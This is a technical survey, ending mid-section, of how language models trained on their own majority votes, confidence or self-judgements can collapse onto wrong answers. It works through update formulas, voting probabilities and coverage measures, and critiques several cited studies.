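# Model collapse in self-training and self-rewarding loops: poor starting models and the sample budgets needed to escape

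## Training a model on its own judgements, and what collapse means

Self-training means improving a model with training signals that the model itself produces. Language models usually do this in a loop. The model answers a set of questions, a scoring rule rates the answers using only the model's own probabilities, votes or written opinions, with no outside check, and a training step makes the top-rated answers more likely. Developers want such loops because correct answers are expensive to collect, and in some subjects nobody has them. Accuracy often rises at first but can later fall until the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, which researchers call collapse.

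A model cannot gain information by rereading its own output, but training on its own judgements can still improve it at first. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains these early gains by a gap between checking and producing. Computing how likely a model is to give a particular response is easy, but finding its most likely response is, in the worst case, computationally intractable. A model may therefore seldom produce good answers that it would score highly, and training can make those answers more frequent. The paper calls this sharpening, which means moving probability towards the responses the model already scores highest. Those responses may be incorrect, which causes most of the problems with self-training.

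### One round on one question

A language model assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to each possible response y to a prompt x. Running the model means drawing a response at random according to these probabilities. Researchers call π the policy, and the single most probable response its mode. Where questions have short final answers, one can add up the probabilities of all responses that end in the same answer. The answer with the highest total is the mode among answers.

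Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" Its responses end in the correct answer, 408, with probability 0.5, in 398 with probability 0.3, and in something else the rest of the time. In a training round, the model might first sample eight responses, of which four end in 408, three in 398 and one in 418. The responses are then scored. Under a voting rule, the four with the most common answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Finally, the model is updated to make the rewarded responses more likely.

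Reinforcement learning is the general name for updates of this sort, which adjust a model so that high-reward responses become more common. Without a brake the training would push all the probability onto whatever scores best, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the model, the reference model. The training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

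where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the reference, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that everything sums to 1. With β = 1, responses ending in 408 gain a factor of about 2.7. Their share goes from 0.5 to 0.73, and the share of 398 drops to 0.16. With β = 0.5 the share of 408 reaches 0.88. Real training takes small steps towards this solution and does not jump to it.

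If we swap the two starting probabilities so that the model favours 398, the same calculation raises the probability of 398 to 0.73 and lowers that of the right answer to 0.16. This happens because the reward does not depend on whether the multiplication is correct.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, pursues the same penalised objective using pairs of responses to one prompt. It trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model's probabilities as the baseline. In a self-rewarding loop, the model's own scores determine which response is preferred. Huang and colleagues analyse a variant that also uses the size of the score difference. In this variant, β times the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability from the reference model must match the gap between their rewards. In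 *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this update repeatedly, using each new model as both scorer and reference for the next round. A cruder method is to draw N responses and train the model to imitate the one with the highest self-reward.

### Three kinds of self-reward

The most direct self-reward comes from the model's probabilities. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENT, a method that rewards low entropy. A model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it has a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Entropy measures how spread out that distribution is, so it is low when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. RENT's reward is the negative of the average entropy across the response, so it depends only on the model's confidence.

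RENT raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, by training it on the same questions without their answers. Rewarding the same model only for putting its answer in the right format raised accuracy to 15.6%, as did assigning rewards by coin flip. More than a quarter of the improvement can therefore be achieved without rewarding confidence. Prabhudesai and colleagues also concede that overconfidence "can cause RENT to fail catastrophically", though they found the model well calibrated overall on their benchmarks.

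Intuitor, the method of *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses a closely related reward called self-certainty, the average distance of the next-token distributions from a uniform one. In October 2026, researchers were still studying whether raising this average gives lasting gains. That month, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) proposed rewarding comparisons between the certainty profiles of competing responses instead of the average. Theorists mostly prefer a simpler reward, log π(y|x), the log-probability of the whole response. Maximising the penalised objective with this reward and β = 1 squares every response's probability and rescales the results, which makes the sharpening easy to see.

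Majority voting uses the model's final answers and ignores how confidently it wrote them. The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For each question, they drew 64 responses, took the most frequent final answer as the label, and trained on 32 of the responses with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 but slipped from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Majority voting needs answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics but not essays. Even so, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes it as the most common choice in training without labels. Nobody has settled when the votes are reliable, and as late as November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time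 Reinforcement Learning* noted the lack of a formal framework for determining this.

For open-ended tasks, the model can write an evaluation of its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 2 70B to grade its responses out of five, with a point each for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. The model produced four responses to every prompt and graded each three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses were then paired for DPO training. Over three successive models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard instruction-following test, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%.

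This loop relied on human input more than its name suggests, since it began with 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 grading examples that Yuan and colleagues had filtered for agreement with human rankings. Its gains did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning, where the difference between a pleasing response and a correct one is clearest. Later variants changed what the model judges. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that shows the model two responses side by side and has it choose one, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge single steps of a mathematical argument.

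Evidence about one kind of reward does not necessarily apply to another. The broadest comparison so far, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), covers probability-based rewards and votes but leaves out general written-verdict methods.

### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

The idea is older than language models of this kind. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) traces self-training back at least to work by Yarowsky in 1995. Deep learning researchers adopted the version that Lee introduced in *Pseudo-Label* (2013). Lee trained a network on a few labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, treating the network's most probable class for each unlabelled image as its true label. With 100 labelled images, the error rate fell from 21.9% to 16.2%.

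Lee also showed that training on pseudo-labels amounts to minimising the entropy of the network's predictions, which is nearly what RENT did twelve years later. The method works if the classes form well-separated clusters, because minimising entropy then tends to place the decision boundary in the empty space between them. Early pseudo-labels are often wrong, so Lee set their weight to zero at the start of training and increased it gradually.

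That precaution guards against a fault that later work named confirmation bias. A network's mistake becomes a label, and training on that label makes the network more certain of the mistake and harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 true labels, naive pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4%. Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and the matching blends of their labels, cut that to 7.2%, partly by making the network less confident. With only 500 true labels, the error rate with mixup was 32.1%, so Arazo and colleagues added a guaranteed minimum of truly labelled images to every training batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that the bias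 is worse when labels are scarce, and that better pseudo-labels early in training reduce it.

Neither mixup nor putting true labels in the batch transfers easily to a self-rewarding language model. Mixup keeps confidence low, which conflicts with an entropy reward that raises it, and a loop without outside labels has no true labels to add.

### Two things called collapse

In a self-rewarding loop, collapse shows up as self-reward that keeps rising while accuracy falls. He et al. saw this when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on its own majority votes. At first the model matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers, but then its votes grew more unanimous and less often right. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested the cause by comparing training on true labels, on majority-vote labels, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones masked out. Training on the unmasked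 votes brought a short improvement and then a rapid decline, while masking the wrong labels kept performance stable. This is good evidence that the wrong labels cause the decline, as in confirmation bias, although masking them requires knowing the true answers.

Generational model collapse is a different process with a similar name. It concerns models that learn from text or images produced by earlier models, as may happen when developers train on web pages filled with the previous generation's output. It can occur without anything scoring that output. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024, partly through a simple mathematical case in which one fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the fitted curve, and repeats the process. They proved that if each fit uses only the latest data, the spread shrinks to zero while the centre drifts ever further from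 that of the original distribution.

The case assumes that each generation's data replaces the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that discarding the old data causes most of the damage, and that keeping it alongside the new data avoids collapse. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this claim in further settings in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024). They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on instruction-following data. Replacing the data each time made the model steadily worse on real text, but accumulating it did not. For the bell curve, they derived the exact limit of the expected variance, which is about 98% of the original with 100 samples per generation and nothing discarded. They also tried accumulating the data but training each model on a fixed-size sample of it. Losses rose further than under full accumulation, then usually levelled off.

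Later work has focused on how much real data a chain of models needs. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the error. The part of the bound due to drift grows in proportion to the number of generations when the share of real data approaches zero, but stays below a fixed limit when that share is constant. After 50 generations, the multiplier on this part is near 50 in the first case and just under 10 when a tenth of the data is real.

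*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) sets a higher standard by requiring later models to outperform the first. In the paper's simplified next-token model, accumulating old data cannot achieve this because it adds no new information about the true distribution. Fresh real data can, but only if the training sets also grow. If they stay the same size and one-tenth of each is fresh data, the long-run squared error is still roughly five times that of the first model.

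Their formula for the worst case, with no fresh data and a constant sample size, helps to separate the two kinds of collapse. The limiting error equals that of a model that always produces one token, picked at random in proportion to its true frequency. Both processes can therefore end in a model with no variety, but for different reasons. In the generational case, the output that survives depends on chance in sampling, and larger samples slow the drift. Bakshi and Chakraborty show that large enough training sets keep even purely synthetic training close to the first model's error. In a self-rewarding loop, the surviving output depends on the scoring rule, which rewards the answers the model already produces most often. If its most common answer is 398, drawing more responses per question makes the vote more likely to select 398.

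## How a small lead in the model's own votes becomes certainty

One round of voting raises the probability of whichever answer is ahead. Over repeated rounds, the gains compound and can turn a narrow lead into near certainty. This is easiest to follow on a single question, ignoring for now that a real model trains on many questions at once and that they affect one another.

### The exact update

Let p be the total probability of the responses that end in the majority answer. Researchers use "majority" loosely here, for the most frequent answer, even if it has under half of the votes. Under a voting reward, the exact solution of the penalised objective changes this total to

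p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of an answer divided by the probability of everything else. Dividing p_new by 1 − p_new cancels the denominator and leaves

p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

So each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, and k rounds multiply them by e^(k/β).

Suppose, for 17 × 24 again, that the model's responses end in 398 with probability 0.40, in the correct 408 with probability 0.35, and in other numbers the rest of the time. With β = 1 the factor is about 2.72. If the vote picks 398 every time, its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in the first three rounds, while that of 408 falls to 0.21, 0.10 and 0.04. After five rounds, 398 reaches 0.99. The formula does not include the size of the lead, so 398 would have followed the same path if 408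 had started at 0.39.

The lead compounds because He and colleagues measure the penalty from the model as it stands at the start of each round. If they always measured it from the original model, every round with the same winner would have the same solution, and 398 would stay at 0.64. In practice, a penalty tied to the original model is often missing or very weak. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs, and adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They suggest that the reward and the penalty pull against each other and make training oscillate. The formula offers a simpler explanation. At β = 0.005 the odds factor is e^200, so even solving the objective exactly once from the original model makes the winning answer practically certain.

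Other self-rewards compound differently. The log-probability reward with β = 1 squares the probabilities in every round. If 398 and 408 are treated as single responses with probabilities 0.40 and 0.35, the ratio between them grows slowly at first and then very fast, from 1.14 to 1.31, 1.71, 2.91, 8.5 and 72 over five rounds. He et al. sketch a proof that any reward that ranks more probable responses higher produces the same feedback. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, because an improbable response can also have high self-certainty.

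### A theorem, and the rate it promises

For majority voting, He and colleagues state a convergence theorem. It concerns training in which each round takes only one gradient step, a small adjustment in the direction that raises the reward, and it makes two assumptions:

- The majority answer is the same in every round.
- Every update raises that answer's probability.

It concludes that p converges to 1 and that the remaining gap, 1 − p, shrinks geometrically at the rate e^(−1/β). In the limit, the model behaves like the original model restricted to responses that end in the first majority answer. The model may still write many different derivations, but they all arrive at 398. The result neither assumes nor implies that this answer is correct.

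These assumptions do not support the stated rate, or even convergence to 1. A probability can rise in every round and still stop short, as in the sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875, which never passes 0.5. The proof in the paper's appendix relies on a stronger condition, namely that each update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the exact solution. That does guarantee convergence to 1 as long as the majority answer never changes. If each step covers exactly the fraction η, the gap eventually shrinks in each round by a factor close to

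1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

which equals e^(−1/β) only when η = 1, that is, when every round reaches the exact optimum. One gradient step normally does not. With β = 1, a full solution removes about 63% of the remaining gap per round in the long run, while a step that covers a tenth of the distance removes about 6%. Cutting the gap tenfold then takes some 35 rounds and not two or three. The theorem is better evidence about where training ends up than about how soon it gets there.

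### What one gradient step does on average

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* calculates the effect of single training steps in the smallest nontrivial case, with two possible answers and three votes. Let p be the probability of answer A and 1 − p the probability of answer B. Training adjusts the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Under REINFORCE, the simplest update rule of this kind, each rewarded A raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and each rewarded B lowers it in proportion to p.

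Consider any one of the three votes. It is an A with probability p, and it then earns a reward unless both other votes are B, so with probability 1 − (1 − p)². It is a B with probability 1 − p, and then earns a reward with probability 1 − p². The average push, or drift, is

F = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p[1 − p²]

The two brackets differ by p² − (1 − p)², which is simply 2p − 1, so

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

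On average, each update changes z by the step size times the drift F, which is zero at p = 0, p = 1/2 and p = 1. The balance at one half is unstable, because the drift at p = 0.51 raises p further, and the drift at p = 0.49 is equally strong and lowers it further. Real updates use three random votes rather than their average, so p cannot stay at one half, and which answer takes over is random.

At p = 0.52, answer A has a narrow lead but still loses 47% of three-sample votes. Small steps average over many votes, so the leading answer usually wins. But the theorem assumes that the majority never changes, and on a close question that depends partly on chance.

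The drift rises from about 0.005 at p = 0.51 to 0.048 at p = 0.6, peaks at 0.096 near p = 0.79 and falls to 0.010 at p = 0.99. Sharpening therefore starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again. Near certainty the model produces almost no dissenting votes, and the log-odds barely move. Each step then shrinks the gap 1 − p by an amount proportional to the gap's square, which is slower than any geometric rate. Halving a gap of 1% takes ten times as many steps as halving a gap of 10%. Even the stronger condition in the proof fails in this small model, because the fraction of the remaining distance that each step covers tends to zero. The wrong answer still becomes nearly certain, but later than the theorem suggests.

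### Training on one question at a time

He and colleagues checked the predicted rise on four problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. They trained on each problem separately and drew 1,024 responses at every step. The majority answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the votes rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The share started between 7% and 15% and reached 18% to 40% after ten steps, 80% to 91% after twenty, and 98.5% to 99.8% after fifty.

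With so many votes, however, the leading answer is unlikely to lose by chance. The same paper's ordinary runs used only eight responses per question. An answer with a 7% share is missing from eight responses more than half the time, and then it cannot win. The four runs show what happens if the majority is stable, but they provide little evidence about how stable it is with small groups.

A larger experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, again on each one alone, with eight responses per step for 100 epochs, or passes over the problem. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, not a majority vote, so the experiment tested sharpening in general and not the voting theorem. Before and during training, He and colleagues checked the model's greedy answer, which is produced by always taking the most probable next token.

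On 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed correct or stayed wrong while the model grew more confident in it. Of the other three, one went from correct to wrong and two went from wrong to correct.

On both problems that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct during training, even while the greedy answer was still wrong, so the improvements are not clear evidence of self-correction. The greedy answer can differ from the highest-reward response because greedy decoding commits to one token at a time. A promising first step may lead to a continuation with low probability, so the greedy response may not have the best average score. Training strengthened the highest-reward responses, and the greedy answer then changed to match them. On the problem that went from correct to wrong, the top-ranked response kept alternating between right and wrong. He and colleagues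 conclude that training amplifies preferences rather than correcting them, and all three changes are compatible with this if "preference" means the ranking under the reward. The sample is small, and three changes in 25 are consistent with a true rate anywhere between roughly 3% and 31%.

### Why more votes do not rescue the right answer

A natural remedy for unreliable votes is to collect more of them. Suppose there are only two answers and the correct one has probability 0.4. It wins a vote of three if it appears at least twice, which happens with probability

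0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352

When there are two possible answers and the model draws the correct one with probability 0.4, the chance that a majority vote picks it falls to 0.27 with nine votes and about 0.05 with 65. Condorcet described in 1785 how a majority is more reliable than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. With more than two possible answers, a correct answer with a share of 0.4 gains from extra votes, even though that is below one half, if no wrong answer has a larger share.

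Extra votes also speed up the drift. With p = 0.4, F is −0.048 for three votes and −0.101 for nine, and it approaches −0.24 as the number of votes grows. The mistaken majority wins more often, so the updates cancel one another less.

This fits what He and colleagues saw when they varied the number of responses per question in full training runs. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within 220 steps with 16, but it remained stable for a full pass over the data with eight or fewer. Those runs used about 17,000 questions, so effects between questions may also have contributed.

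### How normalization punishes dissent

With plain 0-or-1 rewards, a response that disagrees with the majority gets no reward. Most voting systems for language models instead use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward of its group, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of the response.

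Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, work out what this does to majority voting. If a share v of the answers in a group matches the winning answer, the average reward is v and the standard deviation is √(v(1 − v)). Each matching answer has an advantage of √((1 − v)/v), and each of the others has an advantage of −√(v/(1 − v)). For a group of eight, the values are as follows.

| Votes for and against the majority answer | Advantage of each supporter | Advantage of each dissenter |
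|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 6 to 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 to 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 to 0 | 0 | no dissenters |

As more responses agree, each agreeing response gets a smaller boost and each disagreeing response gets a larger penalty. If seven responses end in 398 and one ends in 408, the one ending in 408 gets the harshest penalty in the table. GRPO limits how much one update can change a response's probability, but this does not reverse the direction of the change.

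Chen and colleagues say that the penalty diverges as v approaches 1, but in a group of G responses it cannot exceed √(G − 1), which is about 2.6 for eight responses and 5.6 for 32. Minority answers also become rare. When the majority answer has probability 0.99, about 92% of groups of eight are unanimous, so all their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The total drift can therefore fade near certainty even though each minority answer is penalized heavily. For two answers and three votes, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* finds that GRPO's average drift is exactly √2 times F, so normalization speeds up the process in this case but leaves the balance point at one half.

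Chen and colleagues counted the distinct answers that Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave to each question during training. Under majority voting, the count soon fell to about one. Penalizing answers that disagree with the majority probably contributed, but the comparison does not separate this effect from the sharpening that voting causes anyway.

### When the correct answer stops appearing

An answer that has lost its lead might still recover under a better reward, such as a proof checker that marks it correct, but only while the model still produces that answer. If the model stops producing it, no reward can favour it, however accurate, so recovery faces a second obstacle besides the vote itself.

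If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, then n independent responses all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, eight responses all miss it 66% of the time, and 64 responses all miss it only 4% of the time. When p is 1%, even 64 responses all miss it more often than not. A 95% chance of seeing the correct answer at least once takes about 3/p responses, or about 300 when p is 1%.

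In the example with 398 and 408, the model quickly becomes unlikely to produce 408. At the start, a group of eight responses has only a 3% chance of not including it. That chance rises to 44% after two rounds of the exact update, 72% after three, and 95% after five. By then, a perfect checker would find a correct response to reward in only about one group in twenty.

An answer can vanish even without reward, as in generational model collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) studies a process that draws n samples from a model with two outcomes, sets the new probabilities equal to the observed frequencies, and repeats. An outcome that fails to appear once has probability zero from then on. The paper also shows that forgetting can be slow, taking a number of rounds roughly proportional to how often the outcome occurred in the original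 data. Unlike this process, voting also pushes the model away from minority answers.

A language model differs in that it never assigns a possible response a probability of exactly zero. An answer that drops out of the samples can in principle come back, for instance as a side effect of training on something else. But while it is absent, updates on its own question don't raise its probability.

### Correct answers that were winning and lost

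Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of correct answers disappearing, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on four mathematics benchmarks by majority voting, taking 64 votes per question and using 32 of the responses for each update. For every question they compared the share of correct responses at the first three checkpoints with the share at the last five.

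A question counted as degraded if at least half of the early responses were correct and that share later fell by more than 20 percentage points. It counted as learned if the share of correct responses rose from under 15% to at least 50%. Pooled across the three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 21.6% of questions were degraded and 0.7% were learned, a ratio of about 31 to 1. Another 44.5% were reliably correct throughout.

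The ratio overstates the imbalance because the definitions of "degraded" and "learned" are not symmetrical. A question that improves from 30% to 100% correct counts as "marginal stable", not learned. The results also differ widely between models. On MATH-500, 53.8% of questions degraded and 0.2% were learned for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 13.8% and 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's MATH-500 results account for almost four-fifths of all the degraded cases in the pool. Qwen3-4B, which barely degraded, was reliably correct on 74.4% of MATH-500 questions from the start.

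Some of the Llama results are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy on the MATH-500 questions that degraded fell by an average of 63 percentage points, which should have lowered overall accuracy by about 34 points. Yet the reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues say that gains on questions the model could already solve offset the losses, but only 2.8% of questions ended up in the reliably correct group, far too few to do so. The accuracy figure may come from an earlier checkpoint. The study provides good evidence that the weakest model lost many correct answers, but its evidence on the net effect on accuracy is weaker.

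Lin and colleagues tracked how often the correct answer won the vote on questions that ended up degraded or had been wrong all along. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the rate began near 58% and was close to zero by the final third of training. Some decline is expected because they selected these questions for their bad outcomes. Before the drop, the winning answer kept changing from one step to the next, and 41.1% of the model's responses were correct. Once the changes died down, only 3.3% were correct. The paper calls the early period the extinction window because correct answers have not yet disappeared and can still win the vote.

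The theory of an isolated question predicts the opposite. On a degraded question, at least half of the early responses were correct, so the correct answer led and should have moved towards certainty. The 58% starting rate is consistent with this early lead. Degraded questions make up about 60% of the tracked group, so the rate is close to what we would see if the correct answer had at first won on nearly all of them and on none of the others. With 64 votes per question, chance in the sampling is unlikely to overturn so many correct majorities. A more plausible cause is training on the other questions, which changes the same model parameters. When He and colleagues trained on single problems, only one of the 25 went from correct to wrong, though they used a different model and reward.

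Lin and colleagues also tried to protect correct answers without labels. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward on questions whose winning answer keeps changing and gives a small reward to runner-up answers with at least a quarter of the responses. It also skips most updates on questions where answers once competed closely but one now dominates. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the share of questions with a marked decline, including milder cases, fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, and the reliably correct share rose from 2.8% to 32.0%. The share that was wrong throughout barely changed, from 36.4% to 35.2%. The method preserved many answers the model already got right but added very few new correct ones.

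## How to measure whether a starting model is good enough

Self-training mostly strengthens answers that the model already favours, so the result depends heavily on the starting model. Theorists usually describe the starting model with a single number. Because this number depends only on the model's own probabilities, defining it requires no answer key, but it also can't show whether the model's favoured answers are right.

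### The coverage coefficient

For each prompt x, let y*(x) be the mode, the response with the highest probability. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

C_cov = E[1 / π(y*(x)|x)]

where E is the average over prompts. A response with probability p takes 1/p independent draws on average to appear for the first time, so the coefficient is the average wait for the mode. It equals 1 if the model always gives the same response to a prompt, and it grows as the model spreads its probability more widely. Bounds on the number of samples for one round of training grow with it too.

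Fu and colleagues use the same formula but call it the policy condition number, κ. They borrow the name from numerical analysis, where a large condition number means that small errors can have large effects. The definitions differ only when several responses tie for first place, in which case Huang and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tied responses. Fu and colleagues assume that there are no ties.

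If a model spreads its probability almost evenly over M possible responses, its most likely response has a probability just above 1/M, so κ is close to M.

Long responses also produce a large κ, even if the model assigns a fairly high probability to every token. If the top token has probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the mode has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰ and κ is about 38,000. With 1,000 tokens, κ is about 23,000 even at a probability of 0.99 per token.

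The mode can be easy to find even when κ is large. In the 100-token example, greedy decoding produces the mode exactly, although the mode has a probability of only about 0.00003. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds a unique mode if its probability is above one half, and that it can fail at or below one half. Fu and colleagues prove that some low-confidence models produce poor output under greedy decoding. They write that a low-confidence model is certain to do so, but the 100-token model is a counterexample.

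A few prompts can also dominate the average. If the mode has probability 0.5 on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the other 1%, then

κ = 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,000

The mode turns up after two draws on a typical prompt, yet κ is the same as for a model that needs 10,000 draws on every prompt. A small κ is more informative. If κ is 10, at most 1% of prompts can have a modal probability of one in a thousand or less, because a larger share would push the average above 10.

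This makes κ hard to estimate. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of the difficult 1%, which would make the estimate 2 instead of 10,000. On a difficult prompt, the sampled responses may not include the mode, so the most probable one gives only an upper limit on 1/π(y*(x)|x). The median modal probability, together with the share of prompts below some cutoff, would be more informative to a developer than the average.

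### Whole responses and final answers

The definition counts two responses as different even if they differ only by a comma. For a model that reasons before it answers, this makes κ far larger than the model's uncertainty about the answer would suggest. Suppose a model answers 408 with probability 0.9, through 1,000 equally likely derivations, and every other response is less likely than any one of these. Each derivation has probability 0.0009, so κ is about 1,100 for this prompt. The most likely answer has probability 0.9, so the final-answer κ is about 1.1.

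Final-answer κ can never exceed whole-response κ, because the most common answer is at least as probable as any one response. But the most probable response may not end in the most common answer. A model might give one short response ending in 398 with probability 0.05, and reach 408 through 700 derivations with probability 0.001 each, for a total of 0.7. Rewarding likelihood would then favour 398, even though voting would favour 408. Huang and colleagues found a related problem on school mathematics questions when they drew several responses from GPT-3.5 and kept the most probable one. This selected short responses with less reasoning, and accuracy could fall as they drew more responses.

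They suggest that κ may still be small in practice, since language models often produce a good response within a modest number of samples. In their tests, most combinations of model and task yielded at least one correct answer in 50 samples for most prompts. However, these tests checked only final answers, while their theorems concern one exact response, and a model can answer correctly half the time without ever writing the same text twice.

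Huang and colleagues recognise that their definition is strict and offer a relaxed version. It replaces the mode with the set of all responses at least 1 − γ times as probable as the mode, where γ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The relaxed coefficient is the average of 1 divided by the total probability of this set, so it is never larger than the original.

How much this helps depends on the model. With γ = 0.5, the near-uniform model's set contains all M responses and its relaxed coefficient drops from M to 1, so the untrained model already meets the training target. The same tolerance doesn't lower the 100-token model's coefficient. If each step offers two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, changing one token makes a response nine times less probable, so only the mode qualifies. Raising γ to 0.9 adds the 100 responses that differ from the mode by one token, which lowers the coefficient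 from 38,000 to about 3,100.

The relaxation groups responses by probability, not meaning, so it can leave out a rare derivation of 408 while grouping together two equally likely responses that end in 408 and 398. To group by answer, the self-reward must instead be the total probability of all responses with the same final answer, which a majority vote estimates. When Huang and colleagues selected answers by majority vote, without any training, the gains were generally larger than from selecting the most probable response.

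### The margin between first and second place

κ also leaves out how far the mode is ahead of its nearest rival. Huang and colleagues call this the margin, and for their reinforcement learning results they assume that on every prompt the mode is at least 1 + γ_margin times as probable as any other response. Fu and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio between first and second place and use its smallest value over all prompts and rounds.

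In the running example, where the model gives 398 with probability 0.40 and 408 with probability 0.35, final-answer κ is only 2.5, but the ratio between the two probabilities is a narrow 1.14. A model whose most likely response has probability 0.01, with 990 others at 0.001 each, has a κ of 100 but a comfortable ratio of 10.

The margin matters more for some training methods than for others. If a method draws many responses and keeps the one with the highest computed probability, even a tiny lead is enough once both candidates are in the sample. A small margin is harder to learn from with reinforcement learning, because two nearly tied responses earn nearly the same reward. Votes are also noisy, so with 64 votes, 398 gets more votes than 408 only about 65% of the time.

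Fu and colleagues argue that exact ties are negligible because they almost never occur in models with continuous parameters. But their error bound divides by the margin, so near ties also matter. A single prompt with a ratio of 1.001 is enough to multiply the rest of the formula by a thousand.

### A perfect score for a wrong answer

A model that always gives the wrong answer 398 has κ = 1, the best possible value. The margin is no better a guide to correctness, because a wide margin in favour of 398 only makes the mistake harder to reverse. The table shows the running example under the exact voting update with β = 1, assuming 398 wins the vote in every round.

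| Rounds completed | Final-answer κ | Ratio of 398 to 408 | Probability of 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 3.1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 8.4 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 23 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 170 | 0.006 |

Both measures of confidence improve in every round, while the correct answer all but disappears.

Fu and colleagues are inconsistent about what a large κ means. In the main text, they correctly describe a model with a large κ as diffuse and lacking in confidence. In the appendix, they say that uncontrolled growth in κ would mean the model is collapsing and becoming narrow and overconfident. By their own definition, κ falls towards 1 as a model narrows. Proving that κ stays below some limit therefore rules out a model that is too diffuse, but not the collapse in the table. They also call κ a measure of the initial model's quality, which is only fair if the mode tends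 to be correct.

There is some evidence that a model's likelihoods indicate which of its responses are correct. Huang and colleagues found that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones, although the difference was doubtful for one of the four model-task combinations they plotted. Keeping the most probable of up to 50 responses also beat a single random draw on every combination they tested. These results are averages over many questions, and they depend on the model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of draws grew, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the model being weak and its likelihoods being a poor guide to correctness.

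### Correct-answer coverage and pass@k

Measuring correctness directly requires the true answers to at least a sample of questions. Correct-answer coverage is the total probability p that the model gives to correct responses to a question, whether or not its most likely response is correct. Researchers usually report a related measure, pass@k, which is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For one question, the probability of at least one correct response is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

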